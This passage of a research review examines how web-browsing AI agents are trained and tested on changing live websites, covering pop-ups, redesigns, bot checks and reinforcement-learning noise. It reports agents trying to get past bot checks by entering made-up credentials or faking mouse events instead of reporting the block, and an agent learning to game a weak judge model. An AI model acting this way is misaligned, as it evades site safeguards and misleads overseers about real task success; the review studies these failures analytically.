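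The double-click versions caused the largest drops, but few live websites need double-clicks outside file managers and similar applications. Pop-ups are far more common, and they lowered the models' scores by about 11 points on average. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button. StressWeb's pop-ups offered more varied ways to respond, which may explain the difference.

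Even without any disturbance, the models scored about 46 points below people on average, and no disturbance added that much to the gap. None of these general-purpose models from 2025 had trained on the undisturbed sites, so although the experiment shows that capable models can be fragile, it can't show that training on scripted pages made them so.

WebForge puts several disturbances on the same site. On a wedding venue site, a cookie banner appears one second after the page loads, and a promotional pop-up appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. Other sites simulate slow networks. The pop-up interrupted even the checking agent, which had to close it and repeat its search. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, solved 75.9% of tasks. Every model faced the disturbances, so these scores don't show how much harder the disturbances made the tasks.

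Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated sites still differ from live ones. The sites have no server behind them and hold at most a few hundred products, while a real shop may have millions. The sites also can't reproduce prices that change by the second or several people editing the same document. As evidence that their results carry over, they note that the leading models rank in the same order on an independent benchmark. This is weak evidence, since the order could stay the same even if every model did much worse on live websites.

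The added disturbances are also rather mild. A banner or pop-up doesn't return once the agent dismisses it. Yuan and colleagues removed the browser's built-in alert boxes because many automation tools can't close them. This made the tasks solvable, but live websites can still use these boxes.

### Failures no agent could avoid

A useful way to tell whether an agent failed for lack of skill is to check whether a careful person with the same browser and permissions could finish the task. People passed every milestone in StressWeb, so the models failed there for lack of skill. But nobody can book a flight for a date in 2024, because the date has passed, and skill at using web pages won't help an agent that a site blocks.

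Some agents could perhaps get past a CAPTCHA, but *Emergence WebVoyager* argues that expecting them to do so is unrealistic and ethically problematic. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested agents on websites built to study them, and Anthropic's Claude browser agent refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 attempts. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would score these refusals as failures, even though the agent was following its safety guidelines.

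An agent's response to a block still depends on its skill. In the same tests, an agent called Skyvern sometimes reloaded the blocked page in an apparently endless loop, or entered made-up credentials to create an account. *ClawBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow. By turn 19 it had correctly recognised a bot check that it couldn't easily pass, but at turn 33 it was still trying to fake mouse and touch events. It then moved to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped without submitting anything. The agent couldn't have avoided the block, but it could have reported it at turn 19 and asked the user what to do.

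Counting blocked attempts as agent failures also distorts training. Suppose an agent would complete a task in all eight attempts of a GRPO group, but a bot check stops three of them. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so the five successes get an advantage of +0.77 and the three blocked attempts get −1.29. The update then discourages everything the agent did in those three attempts, including the correct steps. If researchers can identify the blocked attempts and leave them out of the group, the other five all have the same reward, and the update correctly changes nothing.

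## Why do changing pages make tasks of many steps harder to plan?

To plan a task, an agent has to assume that what it knows about a site will still hold when it acts. A long task depends on this assumption at every step, instead of just once as in a one-click task, and one mistake can make the rest of the plan useless. The agent can be wrong because it hasn't yet seen an important fact, because the site has changed since its last visit, or because the page changes while it is thinking.

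### Hidden facts, redesigns and moving pages

Suppose an agent has to buy boots in size 42, and the shop shows the stock level only after the customer picks a size. If size 42 has sold out, the plan "pick size 42, click Buy" fails, even though nothing on the site has changed. The stock level is hidden but fixed, so the same clicks would fail in every attempt. In a scripted environment, an agent can fail this way, start again and learn to check the stock before clicking Buy.

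A site's design can change between visits. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt the same websites in the styles of different years. On the most recent version of their news site, the agent has to click an icon to open the search box before it can type. An agent that learned to type straight into the box would miss this step. Content can change too. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) point out that a shop's homepage may show different products each time, so repeating the same actions can lead to a different result.

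A page can also change after the agent looks at it but before the agent clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. The agent picks a spot to click, an advertisement then appears over that spot, and the click opens the advertiser's site. People rarely have this problem because they notice the advertisement and move the mouse. An agent's model, however, typically needs 5 to 15 seconds to reason about one step, and it doesn't see the page during that time.

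Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Seven clicked on whatever had moved into the spot they had chosen. The other three avoided this by naming the element they wanted instead of giving its coordinates. But naming the element doesn't help if it stays in place and its meaning changes. In one test, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed. The researchers timed the changes on the purpose-built pages to happen while the agent was deciding, so these tests don't measure how often such changes happen on live websites.

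One remedy is to check the page again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues had the browser record every change while the model generated its next action, and cancelled the action if there were any. This cut the time during which a change could go unnoticed from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds, and prevented all 14 failures in the agent they tested. A warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. But the check only stops the agent and alerts the user, so the task is left unfinished, and this can happen even when the change is harmless, such as a refreshed advertisement.

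### Adding time and version to the state

On paper, a wider definition of the state removes non-stationarity. Let v be the site's version and c the clock time, and count both as part of the hidden state. Then

T*(s′, v′ | s, v, c, a) = T_v(s′ | s, a, c) × Q(v′ | v, c)

Here T_v is the transition function of version v, and Q is the probability that the site moves from version v to version v′ at time c. The new function T* never changes, so the process is stationary again. A redesign is now an event within the process, like an item selling out, and the late advertisement is an event that happens at a certain time.

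This doesn't help an agent that met only one version in training. T* also covers the other versions, but the agent has earned no rewards in them and has learned nothing about them. It also can't see v and has to guess it from the page. Adding the clock creates another problem, because no state ever occurs twice. The agent's performance then depends on whether it can apply what it learned in similar earlier states.

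An agent could also keep learning as the site changes. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, prove a limit on how far an idealised planner of this kind can fall behind. Their planner makes K attempts and relies mainly on the recent ones. V_K adds up how much the rewards and transition probabilities change from each attempt to the next. The planner's total shortfall, compared with the best policy for each attempt that stays close to its existing habits, grows no faster than roughly

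K^(2/3) × (V_K + 1)^(1/3)

Dividing by K gives an average shortfall per attempt of at most about ((V_K + 1) / K)^(1/3). If the site changes by the same amount between every two attempts, V_K grows in proportion to K and the bound does not fall towards zero. If the site stops changing, the bound falls towards zero, but making it ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many attempts. The proof assumes a finite set of states and a planner that knows in advance how much the site will change in total, so the bound is a guide to how learning slows down rather than a prediction for real agents.

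### How long does a fixed plan survive?

The more steps a fixed plan has, the more likely it is to become invalid. If each step has a hypothetical 5% chance of invalidating the plan, a plan of n steps remains valid with probability 0.95^n.

Realistic values of n come from Yang and colleagues, who report that their agent averaged 14.0 steps per task early in reinforcement learning and 8.9 later on. With a 5% chance of a break at each step, a 14-step plan survives 0.95^14 = 49% of the time, and a 9-step plan 63%. If the agent notices and repairs four in five of the breaks, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the 14-step plan survives 0.99^14 = 87% of the time. In this example, repairing breaks raises the 14-step plan's survival rate by 38 percentage points, compared with 14 points from shortening the task to 9 steps.

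The calculation assumes that breaks are independent, so each step carries the same risk regardless of what happened before. Real breaks tend to cluster, since one redesign can break six steps of a plan at once. In the extreme case, a single event with a 5% chance breaks every step, and the plan survives 95% of the time at any length. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often fixed plans fail when breaks cluster at the same average rate.

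It may also make repair look too easy. An agent that misunderstands one change will probably misunderstand the next one of the same kind. Some agents in StressWeb, for example, kept single-clicking buttons that needed a double-click. Repairs also take extra steps, which can themselves fail.

### Fixed plans, replanning and bundles

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) distinguishes plans that the agent writes once from plans that it revises, either when it finds a problem or at every step. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the agent revises its plan at every step. One model writes the plan, a second turns the next part of it into a click or typed text, and the first then writes a new plan based on the resulting page.

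One example is the instruction to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The first plan can't include the contributor's name because the agent hasn't opened the list yet. After the agent opens it, the new plan includes the name, so the plan also serves as a memory. With a fixed plan, the model that carries out the steps might continue to the next one even if a search had returned nothing.

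Replanning can therefore help on a site that never changes. *WebDART* (2025) describes an agent that revises its plan when it discovers a useful filter or sort option. On shopping tasks, this cut the average number of steps from 32.9 to 18.2 and raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.5%. On a forum, the steps fell from 25.1 to 20.8, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. These gains came from finding options that were already on the site, so they are little evidence of how well replanning handles redesigns.

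*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) found little difference on WebArena, where the sites also stay fixed, between a step-by-step agent and one that wrote a full plan in advance. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The step-by-step agent completed 38.41% of the 812 tasks and the full-plan agent 36.29%, a difference of about 17 tasks. These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's results for the five kinds of site, none of which exceeds 13%. The agents also differed less than these descriptions suggest, because the full-plan agent still looked at each new page before choosing an action.

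When results are predictable, frequent replanning may be wasteful. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that making a full plan and revising it only when necessary was as accurate as planning one step at a time, and used less text. However, its tasks involved calling data tools, not operating web pages.

A live page can also change while the agent looks and thinks before each action. At 5 to 15 seconds per step, a 14-step task includes 70 to 210 seconds of thinking. Yang and colleagues reduce this time by letting their agent issue several actions in one step, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. If a step takes ten seconds of thought, these three actions take ten seconds instead of thirty.

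When an agent bundles clicking, typing and pressing Enter into one step, it doesn't check the page between actions. If a pop-up opens after the click, the text may not be entered. Bundles therefore suit short sequences with a predictable result. They also make it harder to tell which action failed, so the agent receives a separate note on the outcome of each one.

### What the agent has to remember

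An agent can repair a plan only if it remembers the plan and knows what its last action did. Yang and colleagues measured how much this information matters by changing one part of the agent's memory at a time and repeating the reinforcement learning. To save computing time, they limited practice attempts to 15 steps in these runs, so the scores differ slightly from those of their final agent. The table gives success rates on live websites, with the change from the standard memory in brackets.

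| Memory during training and testing | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: past reasoning, text feedback, current screenshot | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Without past reasoning | 55.5% (−14.6) | 41.3% (−23.7) | 54.7% (−8.6) |
| Without text feedback on actions | 64.9% (−5.2) | 57.0% (−8.0) | 56.7% (−6.6) |
| With the previous screenshot as well | 68.2% (−1.9) | 65.3% (+0.3) | 59.3% (−4.0) |

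Removing the agent's past reasoning hurt performance by far the most. Without it, the agent has to work out a new plan at every step from one picture and a list of notes.

Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the agent had learned to rely on its past reasoning. Every version started from the same imitation stage, which taught it to work with that reasoning available. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent without past reasoning scored 41.3% after reinforcement learning, below the 47.0% that the imitation-trained model had scored with its full memory before any reinforcement learning.

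Removing the text feedback lowered the score on Online-Mind2Web by 8.0 points, equivalent to 24 of its 300 tasks. A screenshot often can't replace this feedback. If a page looks the same after a scroll, the screenshot may not show whether the scroll failed or the page was already at the bottom.

The second screenshot did not consistently improve results. Its 0.3-point advantage on Online-Mind2Web amounts to one task, and it increased training from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours.

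Training also seems to have encouraged the agent to look for problems. Yang and colleagues searched its reasoning for typical phrases and found that the share of steps in which it discussed an obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, even as its attempts became shorter. Discussing an obstacle doesn't mean the agent overcame it, but the agent has to recognise a problem before it can fix it.

### The same tasks on six versions of a site

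To measure the effect of a redesign alone, Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Versions 1 to 5 imitate successive periods of web design since the early 2000s, and version 6 has a minimal layout. Each site keeps the same content and goals across its versions, so the 231 goals make 1,386 tasks. Programs check nearly all of the results. People completed 97.1% of the tasks.

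The steps to reach each goal change between versions of a site. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, requires an exact title and has no table of contents. Older versions of the shop put product details on separate pages, while newer ones put them in tabs. The average shop page has about four things to click or fill in on the sparsest version and 35 on the busiest.

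Untrained models that worked from images were the most sensitive to these differences. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that reads both text and images, scored between 20.4% and 27.8% on the six versions when it read the HTML. When it used screenshots with numbered boxes drawn on them, it scored between 2.6% and 21.4%. This counts against the argument that screenshots generalise better than page code, at least for a model without special training in using screenshots.

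This study used imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. People checked a plan for each training goal on one version of the site, and GPT-5 then followed the plan on all six versions. A plan such as "find this article and open its related pages" still works after a redesign, although the clicks needed to carry it out change. Smaller models learned to reproduce the 757 successful attempts. To test transfer, Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, on attempts from some versions and tested it on all six with new goals. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

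| Versions in training | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most recent) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Only 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Only 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 alone barely raised the score on version 1 and halved it on version 5. The loss grew steadily with each later design. Training on version 5 alone similarly lowered scores on earlier versions. Training can therefore make an agent worse at handling a redesign.

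After training on five versions, the model scored about 31% on those versions and 29.7% on version 6, which it had never seen. This is encouraging, but variety may not be the only reason. The model also had about five times as many attempts to imitate as it did when trained on one version. On version 5, which both training sets included, it scored 31.0% after training on all five versions and 20.1% after training on version 5 alone. That gain was almost as large as the gain on version 6, so much of the improvement could come from the extra practice. A fair test of variety would keep the number of attempts the same.

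The result also depended on the model. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at greater length scored 29.5% on version 6 without training and 27.9% after training on the other five versions.

Training on all six versions raised Qwen-3 4B's overall score from 20.4% to 37.7% and Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.7% to 27.0%. The tests set new goals on these same versions, so the gains don't measure how well the agents would cope with another redesign. The gains also depended on what the models imitated. On version 6, Qwen-3 4B scored 23.3% when trained only on GPT-5's actions and 38.5% when also trained on GPT-5's written thoughts, plans and notes. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the agent did much better when it kept a record of what it was doing.

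Retraining an agent after each redesign can make it worse at layouts it learned earlier. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, the models became worse at version 6. An agent that works on many sites needs to learn new layouts without forgetting the old ones, since some sites will still be using them.

### Reusing a procedure after the site has changed

Some agents turn successful attempts into reusable procedures, called skills, which may be written instructions or short programs. The model's weights stay the same, so this is neither reinforcement learning nor SFT. A skill is a plan that the agent keeps for later visits, so it is especially vulnerable to page changes.

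Chen and colleagues tested four methods of learning skills on 355 tasks across three self-hosted systems. The agents learned skills on an older version of GitLab (for hosting code) and of Magento (for running a shop), and on one visual theme of WordPress (for publishing). They then attempted the same tasks, with the same data and success checks, on a later version or a different theme. On both old and new sites, the researchers added one of two disturbances. One altered fonts, spacing, button styles and the labels in the page's code that programs use to find elements, and the other opened a window that blocked all clicks on the page until the agent closed it.

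The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Old site | Old, altered look | Old, blocking window | New site | New, altered look | New, blocking window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 |

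Moving to the new site lowered success by between 6 and 17 points. The blocking window lowered it more for every method. Averaged over old and new sites, success fell from 41.0% to 18.7%, and the number of steps rose from 8.5 to 12.0. The task was still possible, and the only extra work was to close a window.

Outdated skills can't explain most of this loss. With ASI, for example, agents called a skill only about 0.29 times per task on the old site with the blocking window, and about 55% of those calls failed. That is roughly 16 failed calls per 100 tasks, while the success rate fell by 29 points, so many agents must have gone wrong while choosing ordinary clicks themselves. The experiment therefore tests how general-purpose models handle interruptions as much as whether old skills still work.

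Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss without retraining. At each step, their method proposes up to two actions, checks which of them the current page allows and has a model choose. In a separate comparison using ASI's skills, this raised average success across the six conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%. Success rose most on the old site with the blocking window, from 26.7% to 33.2%, which recovered about a quarter of the 26 points lost to the window. On the new site without disturbances, it rose only half a point. Checking whether an action is possible can reveal an obstruction, but it can't show the agent where a redesign has moved the button it needs.

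## How are agents trained directly on live websites?

Agents can also train on live websites, where they encounter redesigns, pop-ups and slow pages without anyone having to simulate them. But many attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, and the reward is 0 whether the agent made a mistake or the server went down.

### How outside failures weaken the learning signal

Suppose an agent has two ways to find a product in a shop. Using the shop's filters succeeds 60% of the time, and scrolling through the results succeeds 40% of the time. Now suppose that a share q of all attempts fails for outside reasons, such as a server error, whichever strategy the agent uses. An attempt earns a reward only if the strategy works and nothing outside goes wrong, so

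observed success rate = true success rate × (1 − q)

If q is 30%, the two rates fall to 42% and 28%, and the difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the sum of the two strategies' reward variances divided by the square of the difference. Without outside failures, this ratio is (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.20² = 12. With them, it is (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.14² = 22.7. The agent therefore needs about 1.9 times as many attempts to learn which strategy is better.

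The filters still do better on average. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves a similar result for grading errors that randomly mark a share q of successes as failures. When GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, these errors shrink the average update to 1 − q of its normal size without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the average update in other ways.

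Outside failures also leave more groups with nothing to teach. A group is useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^n and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of groups with identical rewards is therefore

p^n + (1 − p)^n

If an agent solves a task 10% of the time and makes eight attempts per group, all eight attempts have the same result in 0.1^8 + 0.9^8 = 43% of groups. If outside problems cause 30% of attempts to fail, the success rate falls to 7%, and the share of such groups rises to 0.07^8 + 0.93^8 = 56%.

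Larger groups would help, and about 12 attempts per group would bring the share back to 43%. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, recommend larger groups for hard tasks. For a task solved 5% of the time, they calculate that the share of useful groups rises from 34% with eight attempts to 81% with 32. However, they trained their agents on coding tasks, where extra attempts only use more computing time. On a live website, extra attempts also put more load on someone else's server and make the site more likely to block the agent.

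By contrast, when the agent has mastered a task, all eight attempts in a group should earn the same reward. But if outside causes make 30% of attempts fail, only 0.7^8 + 0.3^8 = 6% of groups have identical rewards. The other 94% produce updates that penalise the agent for failures it did not cause.

In a simulator, researchers can reduce this noise by giving every attempt in a group the same faults. When Sakib did this with a small tool-using agent, its final success rate was 5.1 points higher on average than with independent faults, although the experiment missed its preregistered target for learning speed. Researchers can't do this on a live website because they don't control the faults.

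### When the agent causes the failure

The calculation changes if one strategy triggers more failures than the other. Suppose that clicking quickly through the filters sets off a bot check in 50% of attempts, while scrolling does so in only 10%. The observed success rates are then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for the filters and 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% for scrolling. Training will favour scrolling, and more attempts will strengthen that preference, because the error is a bias and doesn't average out as noise does.

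Whether the agent has learned the wrong lesson depends on where people will use it. If a user's browser would face the same bot check, scrolling is the better strategy. But if the site was reacting to thousands of attempts from one data centre, the agent has adapted to a problem its users won't have.

If researchers removed the blocked attempts, the filters would appear to succeed 60% of the time, and the agent would never learn that clicking quickly gets it blocked. They need to know why a site blocked an attempt, but an "access denied" page rarely gives the reason.

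Longer attempts are also more likely to fail for reasons outside the agent's control. If each page has a 3% chance of failing, an attempt that loads five pages avoids failure 86% of the time (0.97^5), and one that loads 15 pages avoids it 63% of the time. Training can therefore push an agent towards shorter attempts, even when checking a few more products would give a better answer.

### Early evidence from Android phones

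Researchers training agents to use phones faced many of these problems first. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a model trained to imitate recorded human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to improve how it operated Android devices. Its success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%. They argued that fixed demonstrations prepare an agent poorly for real interfaces, which behave unpredictably and change over time.

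They also compared a trained agent with frozen weights to one that kept learning. The frozen agent's performance declined within days, while the other's held up. This suggests that live training may have to continue for as long as the agent is in use. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping up with changes, because the second agent also got more practice. A test over a few days is also weak evidence of how fast an agent would decline over a year.

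### WebGym: many sites and a simple algorithm

Hao Bai, who led the DigiRL work, also led WebGym, a system released in January 2026 for training agents on live websites. The team combined ten existing task sets and used GPT-4o to expand them into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites.

For each task, GPT-4o lists the facts that a correct answer must satisfy and sorts them into groups. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner from the Chopin Competition, with details of the pianist and the concert. It has nine facts in three groups. GPT-4o then combines some of the groups to create five easier tasks, such as one that asks only about the pianist. An agent can earn rewards on these even if it never solves the full task.

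Collecting attempts is slow because websites respond at different speeds. In a simple system, all browsers wait for each other at every step, so a single slow page can hold up hundreds of attempts. WebGym lets each browser send its screenshot to the model as soon as the page is ready. It also keeps separate queues for opening pages, taking screenshots and carrying out actions, so a rush of one kind of request doesn't block the others. With 64 processors, collecting 1,800 attempts took 49 minutes instead of 264, and with 128 it took about 30.

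Together, WebGym's agents take about 13 steps per second. The 20 most common websites account for roughly half the tasks, so if WebGym drew tasks evenly, each of these sites would receive an action about every three seconds. Some sites respond to this traffic by blocking the agents. Bai and colleagues saw the share of blocked attempts rise during training, within a range of roughly 2% to 12%. GPT-4o checks attempts for signs of blocking, and WebGym stops using sites that block the agent often. This avoids wasted attempts, but the agent then practises mainly on sites that rarely block it.

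The learning algorithm is a basic form of REINFORCE, a method from 1992. It raises the probability of the actions in successful attempts and ignores failed ones. This differs from SFT on a stronger model's attempts because the agent learns from its own successes, which change as it improves.

Ignoring failures helps on unreliable sites because a blocked attempt, though wasted, doesn't lower the probability of the correct steps that came before the block. But the agent learns nothing directly from its mistakes. To partly correct for this, Bai and colleagues removed steps from the training data if they left the screen unchanged, even when the attempt eventually succeeded. Without this filter, agents often repeated useless clicks, and the best success rate in that comparison was 33.0% instead of 34.5%.

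The test had 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and none of those websites were in the training set. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model completed 26.2% of the tasks before training and 42.9% after. It hadn't first imitated a stronger model, so the gain came entirely from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 27.1% on the same test, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks.

The table shows how the choice of tasks and the length of attempts affected the result. Each row changes one thing from the row above.

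| Training set-up | Best success rate on unseen sites |
|---|---|
| Half the subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, same mix of difficulty | 34.5% |
| All subject areas, easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| All tasks, drawn evenly | 38.2% |
| All tasks, drawn evenly, with shorter attempts | 42.9% |

Training on easy tasks worked better than training on a mix weighted towards harder ones, probably because the easy tasks cover far more websites. The largest gain came from cutting the step limits by a third, to 10 steps for easy tasks, 20 for medium and 30 for hard. Bai and colleagues think shorter attempts focus learning on decisive early steps. Shorter attempts also give a website fewer chances to fail, which may have contributed to the gain.

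The gain on unseen sites is good evidence that live practice can teach general skills, but 42.9% probably overstates the gain somewhat. The figure is the agent's highest test score during training, so chance fluctuations inflate it. GPT-4o judged both the training attempts and the tests, so an agent that had learned to exploit GPT-4o's errors would have scored higher on the test as well.

### OpenWebRL: from 412 examples to live practice

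In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published OpenWebRL, with Bai as a co-author. They started with WebGym's tasks and removed near-duplicates, tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, and tasks on obscure or unstable websites. This left about 2,200 tasks for reinforcement learning. Unlike WebGym, OpenWebRL didn't remove every website that appears in the tests, so its results are weaker evidence of performance on unseen sites.

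Yang and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter model attempt each of 15,601 tasks four times and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge which attempts succeeded. They chose 412 of the successful attempts, preferring short ones and limiting the number from any one site. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate these attempts.

They deliberately kept this stage small. When they used 1,900 less carefully chosen attempts instead, the model started out fairly strong but soon stopped improving and ended up worse. A model that skipped imitation did worse still, staying about ten points behind throughout reinforcement learning. Its success rate on hard tasks rose by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the model that had imitated first.

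The agent makes five attempts at each task on live websites. Every attempt runs in its own isolated browser, so its cookies and crashes don't affect the others. Up to 100 browsers run at once, and every operation has a time limit.

If a site doesn't open, the software tries again several times, which helps with dropped connections and slow scripts. But as *AgentHeal* (2026) points out, retrying can't get an agent past a login wall, a CAPTCHA or a removed page. When network errors prevent a site from opening, the software can blacklist it so that later training avoids it.

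The software records why each attempt ended: the agent finished, ran out of steps or produced malformed commands, or the browser or the machine running it failed. An attempt earns 1 if the agent finishes in the required format and the judge passes it, −1 if it ends because of repeated format errors, and 0 otherwise. If the judge times out or the training infrastructure fails, the software can leave the attempt out of the update.

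The labels miss some failures with outside causes, so these still count against the agent. An agent that runs out of steps at a CAPTCHA gets a reward of 0, just like one that runs out of steps because it searched badly. A browser error can also produce a 0.

**Discarding groups.** The software drops every group in which all five attempts earned the same reward and keeps collecting until it has 48 groups with differing rewards. This handles consistent blocking much better than intermittent blocking. If a site blocks every attempt, the software drops the group, but if it blocks only two, the group stays and the update treats those two as failures.

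It also uses many attempts. If the agent solves a task 10% of the time, all five attempts in a group get the same reward 59% of the time, or 70% if outside failures affect 30% of attempts. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 attempts. The two stages of training needed at most 140 × 48 × 5 = 33,600 attempts in useful groups, so at least 38% of the attempts went unused. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists ways to learn from groups in which every attempt fails, such as correcting the attempts with known answers, though on live websites a stored answer may be out of date.

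The agent trained for 90 rounds with at most 15 steps per attempt, then for 50 rounds with at most 30. The table compares this schedule with fixed step limits.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

A limit of 10 steps was too low for the longer tasks. Starting with a limit of 30 gave no clear advantage over 15, and the longer attempts took much more time to collect. Starting at 15 and then raising the limit to 30 gave the best results, but it beat a fixed limit of 15 by only six tasks on Online-Mind2Web and one on DeepShop.

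### Results and cost

For the 4B model, reinforcement learning added more than imitation did on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, and about as much on DeepShop. It raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web by 20 percentage points, or 60 more of the 300 tasks.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| 4B, after imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
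| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| 8B, after imitation | 66.2% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| 235B model that supplied the examples | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

The 4B model also overtook the much larger model it had imitated, so reinforcement learning probably did more than bring out what the examples had taught. The 8B model did about as well as the 4B one, so something other than model size may have limited the final scores.

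Website access accounts for part of that limit. Yang and colleagues produced these scores with a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. They also inspected 100 failed attempts made without the service. Of these, 51 failed because of access and other website problems, which better reasoning would do little to fix. Another 27 failed because of poor reasoning or missed requirements, 13 because the agent misread or misused the page, and nine because of unclear tasks or judging errors.

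The main run of 90 rounds took about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. A typical run also made 43,200 requests to GPT-4.1 to judge attempts, which cost about $545. Many university groups could afford this, although these figures don't include the browser service or the work of building the system.

### Does the agent have to learn from failure?

Yang and colleagues also tried an algorithm much like WebGym's, in which the agent learned only from its successes. This agent's success rate fell steadily to below 30%, while the success rate of the agent trained with GRPO rose above 50%. These figures exclude attempts that websites cut short. Yang and colleagues concluded that imitating successful attempts isn't enough.

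That result is hard to reconcile with WebGym's, where a similar method produced a gain of almost 17 points. The number of tasks may explain the difference. In its main training, OpenWebRL made 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks, or about 25 per task, while WebGym had more tasks than attempts. An agent that repeatedly imitates its own successes on the same tasks may develop narrow habits. The version without learning from failure also kept the groups with identical rewards, so the comparison changed two things at once and doesn't show that learning only from successes always fails.

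Reusing attempts has limits with GRPO as well. Live attempts are slow to collect, which is a reason to train on each batch several times. Using each batch twice worked better than using it once, but with three uses, success on the test peaked early and then declined, even though training rewards stayed high.

### How a weak judge misled the agent

High training rewards mean little if the judge is inaccurate. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-VL-8B, an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model, as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the agent earned higher rewards but completed far fewer test tasks. It had learned to produce attempts that this judge accepted, whether or not they were correct.

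A small judge can still work if it is trained for the task first. Yang and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first agent scored five points lower than the second on WebVoyager and almost five points higher on DeepShop.

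The 89.8% measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people, so the small judge probably copied some of GPT-4.1's mistakes. But the final tests used different judges, o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web and GPT-4o for the other two benchmarks. In this respect, OpenWebRL's gains are more convincing than WebGym's, because an agent that had only learned to exploit GPT-4.1's weaknesses would have gained less with a different judge. However, all of these judges are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

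### What the agent can't safely practise

Most of these tasks only require the agent to find information, so a failed attempt does little harm. Tasks that place orders, send messages or change accounts are riskier, because reinforcement learning depends on failed attempts. Five attempts at buying a sofa could result in five orders, some for the wrong sofa. Messages reach real people, and a wrong change to an account can lock its owner out. Researchers can't reset the site afterwards, and the agent may also make mistakes when cancelling an order.

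Yang and colleagues warn that errors are especially worrying when agents make purchases or submit forms. In two of their example tasks, the agent has to find men's clogs or a black leather sofa that meets several conditions, and the task ends when the agent adds the product to the cart. The agent can therefore practise searching and choosing without spending money, but it never has to deal with a declined card, a changed delivery fee or a missing confirmation.

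Some habits that help an agent search may be harmful when it pays for something. If a results page shows an error, reloading it and trying again is usually right. But if a payment page stops responding, the shop may already have accepted the order, and clicking "Pay" again could buy the product twice. An agent trained only on searches has no reason to learn this difference.

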